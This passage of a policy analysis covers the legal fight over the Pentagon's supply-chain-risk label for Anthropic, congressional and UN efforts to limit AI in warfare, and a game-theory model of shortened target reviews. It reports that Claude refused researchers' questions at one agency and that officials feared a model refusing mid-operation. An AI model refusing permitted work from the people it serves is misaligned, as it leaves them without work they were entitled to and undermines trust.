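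Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The government feared that troops could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. The majority considered this enough because it read the law as not requiring the supplier to have bad intentions, though the dissenting judge disagreed with that reading.

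The factual case was weaker than that summary may suggest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its model after deployment. The majority still saw a risk because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

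On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had become public by early December.

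### Whether a supplier should set limits

The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected officials, rather than suppliers, should set the limits. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. If each supplier writes its own rules, a commander with five suppliers has five sets of rules to follow, and may learn mid-operation that one set forbids the next step. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic would not allow its software in "battlefield management applications" or weapons development, and that the Pentagon's suppliers are mostly weapons developers.

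Michael's description is much broader than the two bans in the court's opinion. The difference matters because software that plans strikes is a form of battlefield management. Either Anthropic's terms excluded it and Claude should never have been part of Maven, or they allowed it and Michael was overstating the restrictions. Publishing the contract, with secret details removed, would settle this.

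Anthropic's side can answer that a supplier often knows best where its product fails. Amodei said the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Manufacturers routinely state the loads and temperatures their equipment can bear without being accused of taking over military policy. A promise to follow the law also adds little where the law sets no limits. Lyngaas reports that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where they may use AI in the kill chain.

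In an October brief, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties argued that if the Pentagon can blacklist a company over any safeguard it dislikes, no developer can promise to build its products safely. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also reports their complaint that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he issued the formal finding meant to justify it.

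The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic involves two separate questions. The first is whether the Pentagon must buy a product on terms it rejects. It clearly need not, since it could have let the contract end and chosen another model. The second is whether it may also forbid its contractors to use that product, which is a much heavier penalty than ending the contract and the one the courts are considering. A person can agree with the Pentagon on the first question and with Anthropic on the second.

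Separating limits based on reliability from limits based on principle would also help, since Anthropic has argued for both. Suppose a supplier says its model misidentifies one vehicle in 20 and so should not control a weapon. The Pentagon can test that claim, and the supplier can lift the restriction once a better model passes. If the supplier says that a human should always make the final decision to kill, no test can prove that view right or wrong, and an elected legislature is a better place to decide the question.

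The weapons ban did little to prevent rushed approval, even where the Pentagon accepted it. The ban covered autonomous warfare, and Claude could help officers sort through possible targets in Iran because a person approved each strike. An officer who clicked "accept" every 20 seconds would also have complied with the contract. When the Pentagon wanted the ban removed, it turned to other suppliers, so a limit of this kind lasts only while the customer needs that particular product.

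### What the president and Congress have decided

Trump's June memorandum makes it harder for suppliers to set limits. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent a supplier from disabling or degrading a critical system without federal approval. The heads of the Pentagon and other agencies are to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policy. These officials can grant waivers of up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers.

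An army cannot rely on software that a company might turn off during a battle, and the ban on switching systems off addresses that danger. However, the ban does not protect civilians from a hurried review, and a president can replace a memorandum at any time.

A statute would be harder to undo. Congress usually writes rules for the Pentagon into an annual defence authorization act, and the act for fiscal year 2027 was still unfinished in mid-November. The chambers disagreed mainly about total spending and possible new military action against Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the Pentagon's budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Proposals on AI, such as the House's guidelines for software that recommends the use of force, therefore depend on a deal on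 these other issues.

A separate bill, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, would turn limits much like Anthropic's into law. It would bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or using AI in the launch of nuclear weapons. Having Congress set these limits would address the objection that a private company should not make such rules. The bill does not specify how much a person must know before authorising a strike.

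Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could obtain waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds would give an operator a chance to notice a civilian vehicle such as a bus, but it would not improve the review of target lists, because an officer who spent five seconds on each target could still approve 720 an hour. Perhaps more importantly, the group argues that the rule would make human approval the default and full autonomy an exception that someone has to request.

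The November elections improved the prospects for such bills. Democrats won at least 255 House seats and at least 55 Senate seats, counting allied independents, and will run the committees from 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They have promised close oversight of the Pentagon. But if Trump vetoed a limit on AI, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, so up to 35 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Hearings and demands for documents don't require a two-thirds majority, so they are likely to come first.

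### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is building an organisation to acquire autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027.

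Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* states instead that the president can create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the planners' memo. Either way, Congress keeps one strong source of leverage, because the Senate must confirm a four-star commander. Senators could refuse to vote until the nominee explained how the command would test its weapons and who would review waivers.

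Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill would create a command similar to Hegseth's, with its own budget and the authority to run its own operational tests. Testers who work beside the users can find faults quickly, as the engineers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises did. But the command's success would depend on how many systems it fields, and its testers would report to the person responsible for fielding them. If Congress grants the authority, it could also require the independent test office to repeat a sample of the tests.

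### The UN talks

International negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed using the convention's November 2026 review conference to begin negotiating binding rules, and about 100 countries supported having such rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The members decide by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block it.

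States settled on a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because states have agreed for the first time to work on a text, but the agreement creates no new restrictions, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes.

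The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. These rules would let a ship keep its Phalanx gun but prohibit an army from sending a drone to find and attack soldiers on its own. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover software that recommends targets to a person, so it would not have applied to Lavender or to Maven's part in the strike on Minab.

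Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without the countries that object. The ICRC says that 163 states backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Governments did something similar in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty made the weapon less acceptable even to some countries that never signed. But it has weakened recently, with Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrawing because they fear a Russian attack.

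### The argument from rivals' speed

Fear of a faster enemy is the main reason governments give for loosening limits. A force that needs 20 minutes to find and hit a gun will lose its own guns to an enemy that can do it in two. The 2026 doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI when it raises the possibility of complete autonomy. When he announced the new command, Hegseth said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

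A simple model helps to show when this argument works. Suppose two armies each decide whether to keep a full review of targets or shorten it. Let *g* be the military gain from being faster than the enemy, and *c* the cost of the extra mistakes. One army's results are:

| | Enemy keeps its review | Enemy shortens its review |
|---|---|---|
| Army keeps its review | 0 | −*g* |
| Army shortens its review | *g* − *c* | −*c* |

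In both columns, shortening the review changes the army's result by *g* − *c*, so it helps only if the gain from speed (*g*) exceeds the harm from mistakes (*c*). The enemy's choice makes the army better or worse off, but it doesn't change which option is better. If *g* is 3 and *c* is 1, both armies shorten their reviews and end at −1, when they could both have stayed at 0. A treaty would help both, because neither will keep the limit alone. If *g* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, an army that copies a reckless enemy makes its own result worse by 0.5.

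The model assumes that catching up is worth as much as getting ahead. Catching up is worth more when falling behind means losing the war, and a rival's speed then becomes a reason to loosen limits. Ukraine's use of drones that steer themselves through jamming is close to this case.

Speed also helps much more against a missile approaching a ship than against a naval base that has stood in the same place for decades. In the Iran war, US forces could already process more targets than they did, so they had time to check a photograph. General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, told an audience that its system could handle more than 1,000 targets a day "with the capacity to do even more".

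Armies are also likely to underestimate *c*. They feel the loss of their own aircraft at once, as the Air Force did when it took over the Patriot's firing decisions. When the people killed are foreign civilians, most of the harm falls on people with no vote and no say in military decisions. An army that leaves them out will shorten reviews too often, even if it measures the value of speed correctly. This is the best reason for someone outside the military to set some of the limits.

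Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that an enemy can attack a fast automated force by feeding it false data, which can make it quickly waste missiles on decoys or hit its own side. The group also observes that a drone most needs to act alone when the enemy has cut its radio link, which is also when nobody can stop it.

Treaties could slow the race, but states would struggle to verify limits on software. Inspectors can count missile launchers in satellite photographs, but drones that look identical may run different software, which one side can change overnight, and no government will readily show its targeting code to an enemy. States can more easily check limits that leave visible traces, such as a ban on weapons built to hunt people, because investigators can recover a wrecked drone and read its list of targets, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. They can't check how many minutes an officer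 in another country's headquarters spent on a file, so each country would have to enforce a minimum review time on itself.
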